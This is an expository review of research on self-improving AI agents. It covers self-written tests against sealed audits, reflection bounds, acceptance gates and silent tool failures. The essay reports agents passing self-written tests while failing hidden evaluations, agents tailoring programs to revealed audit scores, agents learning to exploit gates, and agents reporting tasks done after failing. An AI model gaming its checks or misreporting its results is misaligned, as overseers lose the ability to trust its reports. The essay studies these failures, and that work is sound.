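An agent that writes its own test still decides what to test, even though a computer runs the test and the result, unlike a grade, does not depend on the model's opinion. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that write programs to play Atari video games.

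Each run starts with a weak program and a set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the agent reads the program, the tests and their results, then rewrites the program and the tests. The new tests give the program a score between 0 and 1, which the agent sees. The final program then plays 30 complete games in a hidden evaluation, six for each of five random seeds. The evaluation also changes how the game behaves, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous action instead of the new one. The agent never sees these results or learns about the changes.

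Seven models each worked on five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 on the agents' own tests, yet 15 of them played worse than random in the hidden evaluation. Six of these 15 were Pong programs, which lost by the maximum 21 points, but random play does hardly better, losing by 20.7. The mismatch between the agents' tests and the hidden evaluation is clearer in the other nine. In Seaquest, for example, GPT-5.5's program passed all the agent's own tests but scored 0 in the hidden evaluation, while random play scores 68.

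Some agents never found a good strategy, and others found one and then lost it. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a program that scored 17.6 in the hidden evaluation, edited it until it scored 7.5, found a version that scored 18.1, and finished at 12.2. The pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed close to 1 throughout.

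An agent can pass its own tests and fail the hidden games without any attempt to cheat. If its program assumes that the paddle always responds immediately, the agent may build the same assumption into the tests. The program then passes the tests but misses the ball in the hidden games. A careful human tester with the same information might also have missed some of these failures, since nobody had told the agent that the game would behave differently. A perfect self-score also means only that the program passed every test, and a poor program can do that if the agent writes easy tests.

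Guo and colleagues compared several rules for deciding whether to keep a new version. One let the agent strengthen its tests but not weaken them. Another required the program to beat a trivial one. A third required the new version to pass the agent's own tests, and kept the previous program and tests if it failed.

In the fourth condition, a sealed audit made the decision. The audit plays the old and new programs in a fixed set of hidden games, separate from those in the final evaluation, and compares their average scores. With A for the audit score, the system accepts the new version if

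A(new) ≥ A(old) − max(δ, ρ|A(old)|)

The last term allows the score to drop slightly, by a fixed amount δ or a fraction ρ of the old score, whichever is larger. If the score drops further, the system restores the old program and its tests. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its version. It can't change the audit or see the audit's games or scores. In the final condition, the researchers used the same audit but showed the agent the scores after a rejection.

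The table gives the hidden Breakout scores of three models after ten rounds. Each figure is the mean of three runs, followed by half the difference between the best and worst runs. Random play scores 1.7 and a human scores 30.5.

| Condition | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.5 | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 19.1 ± 17.9 |
| Tests may only become stricter | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 9.3 ± 2.1 |
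| Program must beat a trivial one | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 |
| Agent's own tests, with rollback | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 7.6 ± 3.4 |
| Sealed audit | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 35.1 ± 26.0 |
| Audit with scores revealed | 28.0 ± 1.4 | 8.3 ± 1.3 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |

These three models scored themselves at least 0.78 in every condition, so nobody could tell from the self-scores which condition produced the better player. The two rules about tests and baselines did not help, and for four of the six models in this comparison, each rule led to a lower score than no protection. An agent can write stricter tests of the wrong situations, and a program that beats a trivial one may still be worse than the version it replaces.

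All six models scored higher on average with the sealed audit than without protection, but each condition had only three runs. For Gemini-3-Flash, the published figures imply that the worst run with the audit beat the best run without it. For Doubao, the best and worst runs with the audit were 52 points apart, so its higher average could easily be due to chance.

Much of the benefit may come from the rollback rather than the hidden games. Because the number of new versions agents proposed differed between conditions in the main comparison, Guo and colleagues ran a smaller one with equal numbers of proposals for four models. The average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with the agent's own tests and rollback, and 15.4 with the sealed audit. The agent's own tests and rollback thus achieved about four-fifths of the audit's gain, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash they did slightly better than the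 audit (16.4 against 16.2). All three conditions reached similar peaks, but unprotected agents lost an average of 6.9 points between peak and final version, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 in the other two.

An agent's own tests can therefore provide useful information when the system uses them to protect an earlier version. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound on the errors of any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see, but the bound depends on how informative that evidence is. In this smaller comparison, the evidence seems to have been fairly informative.

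Keeping the audit's scores secret from the agent may also matter. Revealing them lowered the average for five of the six models and left the sixth unchanged, although the runs varied so much that the size of this effect is uncertain. An agent that sees the scores can start to write programs for the audit instead of the game.

The audit can also accept a worse version. In one run, it accepted a new version because the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, but the final evaluation score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later versions, so the agent kept a decent program but made no further progress. In three other Atari games, the audit improved nine of 12 results, left two unchanged and made one slightly worse.

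### A robot that learned without official results

Agents can also learn a lot without an outside verdict. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot using camera images and the robot's measured positions. After each episode, the model rewrote a text memory of at most 32 kilobytes, with lessons on the procedure, how to recognise completion and how to recover from errors. It normally also received the official verdict and score.

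To find out how much these results mattered, Yao and colleagues had the model work through 20 scenes of each of eight tasks, starting with an empty memory. They did this once with the official results and once without them. Four of the tasks, such as loading a dishwasher and placing utensils in a holder, varied the layout of the objects. On the last five scenes of each of these four, the researchers also tested the model without lessons from earlier episodes:

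| Lessons from earlier episodes | Successes in 20 episodes | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 71.2 |
| Written without official results | 16 | 90.0 |
| Written with official results | 19 | 98.0 |

The model thus gained nine extra successes from lessons written without official results, compared with 12 from lessons written with them. Over all 20 scenes of each of the eight tasks, the mean score was 77.8 without official results and 84.4 with them. Without the results, the robot did better at inserting a peg (18 of 20 scenes, against 13 with them) and tightening a nut (12 against 6), but much worse at placing utensils (9 against 19) and installing a gear (5 against 13). Yao and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, and every memory built on the previous one. An early good or bad lesson could have affected a whole run, so the differences on single tasks may be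 due to chance.

The model still had plenty of evidence from the environment. After each command, it received new images and measurements showing the effect. Before the first episode, it had received notes on a demonstration, including a description of the finished state. The researchers removed the verdict, score and step count from the record and closed every episode with the same message. But the benchmark normally ends an episode as soon as the task is complete, so an episode that stopped just after the peg went in may still have indicated success.

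A model can misjudge the final outcome and still learn from what happened along the way, so these results don't necessarily conflict with RUIBench, where the same model usually claimed completion even when it had failed. If the images show the gripper closing beside a cup, the model can store a lesson about the grasp even if it never learns the official score. This may also be why ReasoningBank's memory helped even though the model judging the attempts was often wrong.

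Official results do not guarantee good lessons either. In one task, the robot had to put pens into a holder. In four of its seven successful training episodes, the official success came while the robot was adjusting a pen that already seemed to be in place. The verdicts were correct, but the images did not show what had caused the success. The model noted in its memory that the adjustments might not have caused it, but still recommended them. With that memory, it succeeded in only 5 of 20 test episodes.

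### When an agent can judge its own work

Self-judgement is most likely to be accurate when checking a result is easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a search, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. An agent can fail many times at such a problem and still recognise a correct answer. Similarly, inserting a peg may be harder for a robot than seeing that the peg is still on the table.

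Recalling a fact offers no such advantage. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle has only the same memory to check it against. This helps explain why Haiku approved so many wrong answers and why looking up evidence helped so much. The chess-like game in S³Gym has a similar problem, because checking a predicted board means working out the position of every piece again. Agents in that game were right only 49.6% of the time about whether a move would earn any reward.

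The agent also has to see what decides success. In Snake, where the board shows the food and the obstacles, the agents' scores agreed with the environment 87.9% of the time on whether a move earned a reward. Agreement was 66.5% in the cooperation game, where the reward depends on an opponent whose strategy the agent cannot see. This comparison is rough, because many moves in Snake earn nothing, so an agent can often be right by expecting no reward. The Atari agents could run as many tests as they liked, but they could not see how the game would behave in the hidden evaluation.

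According to Asadolahi and colleagues, self-graded memory can help when "looks right" tracks "is correct". An agent can sometimes make the two agree by checking another source. The export agent, for example, can find missing orders by comparing the file with the order database instead of relying on the tool's message. But it cannot tell from the file and the database whether the accounts department wanted cancelled orders included.

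## Why reflection cannot add facts about the world

The export agent could not work out what to do with cancelled orders by thinking for longer, because its records would look the same whether or not the accounts department wanted those orders. The agent could guess correctly, but only by luck. Reflection could settle the question only if the records or the model's weights already contained some trace of the answer.

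### The data processing inequality

To state the limit exactly, let W be an unknown fact about the world and T the trajectory. Their mutual information is the average amount by which reading T reduces uncertainty about W:

I(W; T) = H(W) − H(W | T)

H(W) is the uncertainty about W before reading T, and H(W | T) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose the department is equally likely to want cancelled orders included or left out. If the trajectory would be the same in both cases, the whole bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 0. If the trajectory contains a message in which the department says which it wants, the mutual information is 1 bit.

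The agent computes its reflection R from the trajectory, the model's weights θ and chance, because a model picks its words partly at random. If the random part has no connection with W, then

I(W; R | θ) ≤ I(W; T | θ)

The "| θ" means that both sides measure how much a reader who already has the weights would learn about W. Once T and θ are fixed, only chance can change the reflection R, so someone who has read T learns nothing more about W by reading R. A reader of R alone can't learn more than a reader of both texts, and therefore can't learn more than a reader of T alone.

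The weights matter because the model's training data may have included the export tool's manual. Its reflection could then include a correct date format that appears nowhere in the trajectory. The format would be new to the user, but the weights contained it before the run began. If the agent also rereads old lessons while reflecting, those lessons count as part of T.

Mutual information measures how closely two things are connected, not whether a statement is true. Suppose the tool is equally likely to use either date format, as far as the model knows, and returns "export completed" in both cases. A reflection that names a format will be right half the time, however careful the reasoning behind it. Reflection can also lose information. If the trajectory contains the row counts from an export in each format, those counts show which format the tool uses, but a reflection that only mentions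 a server fault leaves that information out.

### Models trained on their own output

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the same argument to models that change their weights by training on text they generated themselves. Let Pₜ be the weights at round t and X the ability the model is meant to acquire. If neither the generation nor the training uses any outside signal about X, then

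I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

The generated text depends only on the old weights and randomness, so it contains nothing about X that the old weights lacked. The new weights depend only on the old weights, that text and further randomness. Each round can therefore preserve or lose information about X, but not add any. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and lists what would break the assumption that no outside information enters: new human data, feedback from an environment, or a fixed verifier that does not depend on the current model.

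An agent like Reflexion acts between reflections, and each attempt brings new responses from the environment, so it isn't closed in this sense. The inequality still limits each step from trajectory to lesson, but the agent can keep learning over repeated attempts.

### How well any rule can separate good from bad

An agent also uses its evidence to make decisions, such as whether to keep a new version of its program. Guo and colleagues derive a limit for any rule that relies only on what the agent can see. Let P₊ be the probabilities of everything the agent might see when the new version is at least as good as the old one, and P₋ the same when it is worse. If α is the chance of rejecting a good version and β the chance of accepting a bad one, then

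α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ assign to the same event. Suppose a rule accepts good versions with probability a and bad ones with probability b. Its error rates are α = 1 − a and β = b, which sum to 1 − (a − b). Acceptance is an event, so a − b can't exceed TV.

The same bound applies to single tool calls. If a service answers "accepted" to both right and wrong calls, and the agent sees nothing else, the distance is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 1. Accepting every call gives 0 + 1, rejecting every call gives 1 + 0, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5. An agent whose calls are right 95% of the time could accept them all and its judgments would be right 95% of the time, but it would catch none of the wrong calls.

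Suppose the agent reads back the stored state, which always matches what it expected after a right call and differs after 90% of wrong calls. The distance is 0.9, so the two error rates can add up to as little as 0.1. The agent reaches this minimum by rejecting a call whenever the state differs from what it expected, which rejects no right calls and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A second check that independently misses 10% of wrong calls would cut this to 1%, but rereading the same outdated copy of the data would not help.

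For a yes-or-no signal, the distance is the difference between how often the signal appears in good cases and in bad cases. A rule based only on GPT-6 Astra's claims of success would therefore have error rates that add up to at least 0.17 in the robot tests by Lyu and colleagues, and about 0.71 in those by Bai and colleagues.

A rule that uses the agent's reflection has the same limit as a rule that uses only the agent's evidence, because the agent produced the reflection from evidence it already had. An extra signal helps only if it makes good and bad cases easier to tell apart.

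### Improving without new information

The main objection is that agents often fail to use information they already have. Reflection can help them use it, which can improve performance a great deal without any new facts.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate this with a search. Suppose one of eight boxes holds a prize. Its position is worth 3 bits, and the row of boxes contains all 3 from the start. Someone who opens four boxes has a half chance of finding the prize. If they don't find it, four boxes and 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so on average they have learned 2 bits. For n boxes, of which the searcher has opened b, the average is

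log₂ n − ((n − b) / n) log₂(n − b)

An agent can learn more from a long trajectory by studying it harder, although the trajectory never changes. In Reflexion's mug example, the agent's first trajectory already contained the lamp's location, and the reflection put it into a sentence that the agent could use on its next trial.

Reflection can also draw on the model's weights, because a model may recognise a good answer more reliably than it produces one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this advantage as the generation-verification gap. A model writes many answers to each question, scores them itself and keeps only those with high scores. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the model keeps 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. That leaves 36 right and 18 wrong answers,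 so accuracy rises from 40% to 67%, a gap of 27 percentage points. If the model kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

To turn the gap into lasting improvement, the model must train on the answers it kept and learn to match their quality. Its answers must also vary, because filtering identical answers achieves nothing. Song and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier on mathematics problems, with 128 answers per question. Small models had no positive gap under nearly all scoring methods, even when they got a fair number of problems right. With some methods, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew with the computing power used to train the model. When models trained repeatedly on their own selections, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds and their answers became less varied.

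Most of these models could not improve themselves on tasks that required recalling facts. But a model can sometimes recognise a fact that it can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated material, they lost the ability to state the fact sooner than the ability to confirm it.

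The two results may differ because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, while Song and colleagues tested whether models could reject their own wrong answers, which were already plausible enough for the models to write.

Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When little had been written about an event, the models could neither state nor confirm the result. With somewhat more coverage they could confirm it, and with a lot they could do both. They could not fully do both for lottery numbers from any year. So the gap between confirming a fact and stating it also depends on the model's training data.

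Models can also keep recognizing an outdated fact as correct after learning its replacement. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to an invented fact in the training text, the models began to state the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. The new text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. If a company changed its export tool's date format, a model retrained on the new manual might use the new format and still approve a call in the old one.

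Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of improvement sharpening. They accept that a model can't create information it doesn't have, but it can judge its own answers during training and shift probability towards the ones it judges to be good. It then no longer has to write many answers and choose among them each time. This is compatible with the data processing inequality. A model that gives the right answer in 40% of attempts already has some information about it, but random sampling hides part of that information. Sharpening removes some of the randomness. Filtering a model's answers can't help if it never produces the right one.

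A run by Wang and colleagues fits this account. They used R-Zero, a method in which one part of the system writes questions, another answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the training target. Over 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4 and was declining from round 9. They also fitted a small model to each round's text and measured how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. This measure had already reached zero at round 3, and they report the same pattern for five other methods. It may be a useful warning sign, but it measures how new the text is rather than how much mathematical information it contains, since random gibberish would also be hard to predict.

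### A closed loop and two open ones

Zenil and colleagues compared closed and open learning in a simulation. Each of 48 hidden rules produced a sequence of zeros and ones, and a program had to identify the rule from a known list of 11,250. The program started with eight symbols of the sequence and added one in each of 14 cycles. In the closed loop, it generated the new symbol itself, using the rule it currently favoured. In the two open loops, it received a true symbol, either from a random position or from the position that its leading candidate rules left most uncertain. As a test, the program then predicted 64 further symbols, where guessing would get about half right.

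| Source of each new symbol | Correct predictions | Rules identified | Average cycles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own favoured rule | 53.8% | 1 of 48 | 14.7 |
| True symbol at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 | 7.3 |
| True symbol at the most uncertain position | 100% | 48 of 48 | 5.0 |

The averages count a rule that the program never identified as 15 cycles.

Much of this result follows from the design, since the open loops received 14 true symbols that the closed loop did not. The simulation also involved no language model. But in every cycle, all three programs were fully consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so a consistency check would have rated the closed loop as highly as the two open loops, which were learning. An agent whose lessons all agree with one another may likewise not be learning.

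The last two rows also show that reasoning can help a program find facts in fewer cycles. Both programs received the same number of true symbols, but the one that worked out where to look needed fewer cycles. The export agent also used reasoning to decide what to check, running the export once to test each explanation. Its reasoning identified two runs that would reveal the cause, but could not reveal the cause without them.

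In another experiment, Zenil and colleagues gave the programs only 16 true symbols and let them consider longer and longer rules. The most accurate program averaged over every rule that fitted the symbols and correctly predicted 74.8% of the next 64, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same 16. More computation improved predictions without new observations. However, the more accurate program had a list of possible rules that included the right one, and this list supplied knowledge much as a language model's weights do.

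### Why no acceptance rule is always right

A gate, an automatic rule that accepts or rejects changes, can also fail when it has all the information. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study gates that receive the full code of an agent and its proposed replacement and must always reach a decision. They prove that no such gate can be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting every improvement) for all possible programs.

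In the proof, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. An agent that scores 0 is given a possible replacement that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. A classical theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts the replacement, it has accepted a program that is no better than the agent, so it isn't sound. If the gate rejects the replacement, it has rejected an improvement, so it isn't complete.

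Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result builds on old ideas and is close to Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding what programs will do. They extend their result to a search that needs to find only one improvement among the proposals, and to gates that use randomness and may be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome replacement harder to write, but it still exists.

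Giving up one of the two guarantees makes the problem solvable. A gate can be sound by rejecting every change, or complete by accepting every change. A more useful gate accepts only changes that come with a formal proof of improvement, so it never accepts a bad change but rejects infinitely many good ones.

Both guarantees hold again if the gate gives each program a fixed time limit, considers a fixed number of proposals, and limits the time spent generating each one. It can then run every proposal and compare the results. The replacement in the proof no longer works, because running the gate inside itself would exceed the time limit. But the guarantees cover only the score within that limit.

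Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong over many updates. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that was slow. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. Every update correctly passed the gate, because each one raised the measured score. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

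### Which assumptions fail for real agents

The data processing inequality applies only when the agent consults nothing new while it reflects. Many agents can open a file, search the web or run a test during reflection. Each result joins the trajectory and can raise the limit the inequality sets, as can a comment from a user. A second model can also contribute facts from its own weights.

Self-training usually uses some outside information too. Developers often choose the training problems, reject answers that fail a test, or stop training when accuracy on known answers begins to fall. Improvement under these conditions doesn't contradict the inequality, but the outside information makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the model's own judgement.

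The testing bound is optimistic for most real agents. A rule can reach the minimum only if its designer knows what the agent would see in good and bad cases, and an agent in a new environment has to learn this from experience. The environment may also change. If a tool starts returning an outdated copy of the data, the agent's read-backs may become much less useful for telling right calls from wrong ones, and the agent may not notice.

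The impossibility proof by Moser and colleagues assumes that programs may run forever and that the gate must handle all of them. Real gates have time limits, and few proposed changes contain a copy of the gate. The proof also doesn't cover gates that consult a person. But an agent can still learn from earlier decisions and reviewers' comments what tends to pass, and so exploit a gate without having its code. The loss in the ten-task example occurs within fixed time limits and without any attempt to fool the gate.

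## What evidence from the environment settles and what it leaves open

An agent that checks its environment can learn facts that reflection alone could not reveal, but those facts may support several different lessons. When the export agent found an empty file and 412 orders in the database, it knew that the export had failed but not whether the date format or the server had caused the failure. An agent can also miss a failure when a service accepts a faulty request without returning an error, or draw the wrong lesson when a sound choice fails by chance. If the agent can alter the measurement, the result may be no more reliable than the agent's own report.

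### What a failed attempt leaves unexplained

When a 16-step attempt fails, the failure shows that something went wrong but not where. If exactly one step was wrong and all 16 are equally likely, finding it takes four bits of information, or four yes-or-no answers that each halve the remaining possibilities. Failing again in the same way provides none of that information. Dixit and colleagues blamed this kind of feedback for agents repeatedly storing the same wrong reflection.

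In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much a correction adds to a verdict. Their agents handled 97 customer requests for a simulated bank. Another model played the customer, and the agents had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. Each agent attempted every request four times, each time in a new conversation. An attempt succeeded only if it left the bank's database in the correct state.

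One agent kept no memory between attempts. A second agent received only the result of each attempt, success or failure, and wrote its own lesson. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead, because it could not verify the right action. A third agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, with a list of where its own actions had differed. The table gives the results for Mistral Large, an open model.

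| Feedback after each attempt | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Gains among the 84 tasks never solved without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 0 |
| Verdict | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 5 |
| Verdict, plus a correction after failures | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 22 |

The three agents started at about the same level, solving six, five and nine tasks on the first attempt. By the fourth, the agent with verdicts solved 14 and the agent with corrections 23. The verdicts mainly helped the agent repeat its successes. Once it had solved a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time, but to solve a new task it had to find the right actions by itself.

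Corrections did not guarantee success either. The agent that received them failed 65 of the 97 tasks on all four attempts, although it had seen the right actions three times before its last attempt. It still had to store those actions in a usable form, find them again, recognise when they applied and carry them out. When it solved a task, it solved the same task again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, improved from 24.8% without memory to 39.7% with corrections. Tablan and colleagues did not test this model with verdicts alone.

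Because the agents attempted the same tasks four times, their memories may have held little more than the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the rules Sonnet stored also helped a different model, Mistral Large, whose success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read them. But both models worked on the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would have helped Mistral Large too.

Tablan and colleagues' results suggest that the rules helped little on other tasks. When an agent first attempted the later tasks, its memory already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet these first attempts went about as well as they did without memory. Tablan and colleagues suspect that each task depends on a different rule.

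The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. In their experiments, the verdicts and corrections were always right. A deployed agent might instead learn from a customer who accepts a wrong answer or a colleague who corrects the wrong step.

### Comparing several attempts

Without a correction, an agent can sometimes find the cause of a failure by comparing its own attempts. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt each task eight times with the same memory, and a model compared the attempts and then wrote a lesson. One task was to create a private project on a code-hosting site and add two people to it. Only one attempt succeeded. The project's front page had a link labelled "Invite team members and collaborators", but it led to a help page instead of the membership form. The new lesson included this fact and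 the route that worked. On four similar tasks, the agent then succeeded in all eight attempts, compared with none without memory.

That is a favourable example, but the averages show the same pattern. On WebArena, lessons from tasks in which most attempts had succeeded raised later success rates by an average of 23.0 percentage points. The gain was 13.0 points when most attempts had failed and 3.3 points when all had failed. With no successful attempt for comparison, the agent could see only what to avoid. Difficulty may explain part of the difference, since tasks on which all eight attempts fail probably resemble other hard tasks.

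Lessons drawn from each attempt separately lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 64.2% without memory to 61.3%. When the model compared the attempts before writing any lessons, the rate was 70.1%. The two sets of lessons may also have differed in number and length, so the comparison may not account for the whole gain.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

An agent can also learn a bad lesson from a correct verdict of success. Some WebArena questions ask for something that does not exist, and the expected answer is "N/A". An agent that gives up can then receive the same mark as one that searched thoroughly. In one recorded attempt, the agent looked at a list of projects, did not finish checking the user's activity, and stopped without answering. The benchmark scored the empty response as a match for "N/A".

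If a learning loop stores that attempt as a success, the agent may conclude that it can answer "N/A" after a short look at the first page. That would be wrong whenever the item was on another page. Song and colleagues warn that such attempts can enter memory as successes and lead the agent to repeat the mistake.

In one system, the model that attempted the tasks also judged, in a separate step, whether each success had been earned. Of the 7,937 attempts that the benchmark counted as successful, the judge flagged 412 as lucky. The expected answer included "N/A" in 193 of these, and in 192 of those the agent had given no final answer. Two people reviewed a sample of the judge's decisions and confirmed 86 of the 94 flagged attempts on which they reached a clear verdict.

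When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with plain success and failure labels, success rates fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website. The judge had also written diagnoses of failed attempts, so the fall reflects the loss of both its judgments and its diagnoses. They link the largest fall, on a map site, to a high number of "N/A" cases. But the shopping site had more of these cases among all flagged attempts (83, against 56 for the map site), and its success rate fell by only 3.5 points.

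### Requests that fail without an error

The bank agents learned that they had failed, but an agent can also fail without receiving an error. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose tools changed but kept accepting old requests. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In the calendar, for example, the field for participants was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. If the agent used the wrong field name, the calendar ignored the field, stored an event with no participants, and returned the same acknowledgement as for a correct request. The agent could still discover the mistake by querying the stored event.

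Six models attempted the same final tasks under three conditions: with no earlier experience of the service, just after completing a similar task on the same version, and just after completing one on the other version. Xu and colleagues kept an earlier task only if the stored result was correct, so every agent with experience had learned a call that worked at the time.

The documentation always described the current version, but in some tests it was incomplete. For example, it might define priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 was highest. In those tests, the user explained the numbers in the earlier task but not in the final one. The table shows the share of final tasks that succeeded.

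| Where the agent could find the current usage | No experience | Experience of the same version | Experience of the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (incomplete documentation) | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Documentation only, for a changed field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Tool definition in the agent's context, for a changed field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Documentation only, for a changed meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |

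When documentation was incomplete, experience helped agents a lot until the service changed, after which agents with experience did worse than those without it. The 63% success rate of agents without experience was partly luck. They tended to follow their own conventions, so they succeeded in every run where January was month 1 but in only 40% of runs where it was month 0.

When the documentation was complete, the agents could have found the answer with one search. Agents without experience searched in every run where only the documentation listed the fields. Agents with experience searched in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Some ignored a change they could see. One model noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field and reasoned: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

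When agents had out-of-date experience and complete documentation, 347 of their 348 failed runs ended with a report that the task was done. With incomplete documentation, 405 of 438 did. Xu and colleagues classified the reports by keywords, so a few may be misclassified. A learning loop that relied on these reports would record each of these failures as another success for the outdated call, so the lesson would seem better supported each time.

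Agents did worse the more they had practiced on the other version. They succeeded in 46% of final tasks after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. In a related test, the final task depended on something from the earlier one, such as who belonged to a review panel. Out-of-date experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the agent kept the whole conversation and by 27 when it kept only a written note. Most of the notes still recorded the old field or value.

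The researchers used small services, changed only one detail at a time, and designed every change to be silent. But silent acceptance also occurs in production services. Xu and colleagues cite tests in which four of five endpoints ignored an unrecognised parameter.

### The effect and cost of reading back

Reading back the stored result nearly always exposed the error. In tests where the tool definition included the current fields or values, agents made the outdated call without checking the result in 184 runs and failed in 183 of them. In another 97 runs, they made the outdated call but checked the result, and 94 of those runs succeeded. Models differed greatly in how often they checked. With typed tool definitions, Qwen3.8-Flash checked after every write and always succeeded, while MiniMax-M3 never checked and succeeded 5% of the time.

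Models that check without being told to may be better in other ways, so Xu and colleagues also added instructions to the final task. All the agents in the next table had outdated experience.

| Added to the final task | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Notice that the service had changed | 50% | Not tested |
| Instruction to read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
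| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

The instruction to read the documentation worked only when it appeared next to the request. When it was in the agent's general instructions, it lowered success to 29%, because agents followed it in the earlier task and then ignored it in the final one. It also did almost nothing when the documentation lacked the answer. Reading back the stored record could still help in that case, because the record described the priority in words such as "Highest", so the agent could see that its number had the wrong meaning and try another.

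The instruction to check raised the number of model calls per task to 6.5 with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation. Agents whose experience was still valid needed 2.9 and 3.1 calls, respectively. Much of the extra work went into correcting errors, so the instruction would add fewer calls for a service that rarely changes.

A service can save agents extra calls by returning the stored record with every response. When Xu and colleagues tried this, the success rate rose from 45% to 79%, and agents needed an average of 4.6 calls. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, however, the agent received a record showing the wrong state and did nothing about it, so returning the record does not ensure that the agent compares it with the request.

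Agents also copied checks from their history, so they evidently learned a procedure as well as a call. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task themselves and included a read-back, agents checked their final result in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%. When the earlier task was one the agents had done themselves, they checked in 30% and succeeded in 46%. Some of the improvement came from the handwritten history itself, since agents succeeded in 58% of runs when the researchers left out the read-back.

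Websites can mislead an agent in the same way. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran the same tasks on normal and altered copies of seven websites. In some altered copies, the agent received a success response although the server had changed nothing, which it could discover by rechecking the relevant page. Six agents failed 70% of 504 such runs, with failure rates from 62% to 94% depending on the model. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, received the false response and declared the task finished without checking the order. It completed the same task on the normal site.

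The agents would have failed some of these tasks anyway, since the published rates imply that they failed about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites. People coped better with the full range of alterations, which also included slow pages and temporary errors. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's success rate fell by 10.0 points on a first attempt and 5.7 points on an immediate second attempt, while the agents' rates on the full set fell by 17.9 to 27.6 points. Yin and colleagues did not publish a separate human result for false success responses.

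### Sound choices that fail by chance

A read-back can establish that an action failed without showing that it was a bad choice. People often judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it, which the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) called outcome bias. In one of their experiments, participants gave a doctor's decision to operate a higher rating when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both cases.

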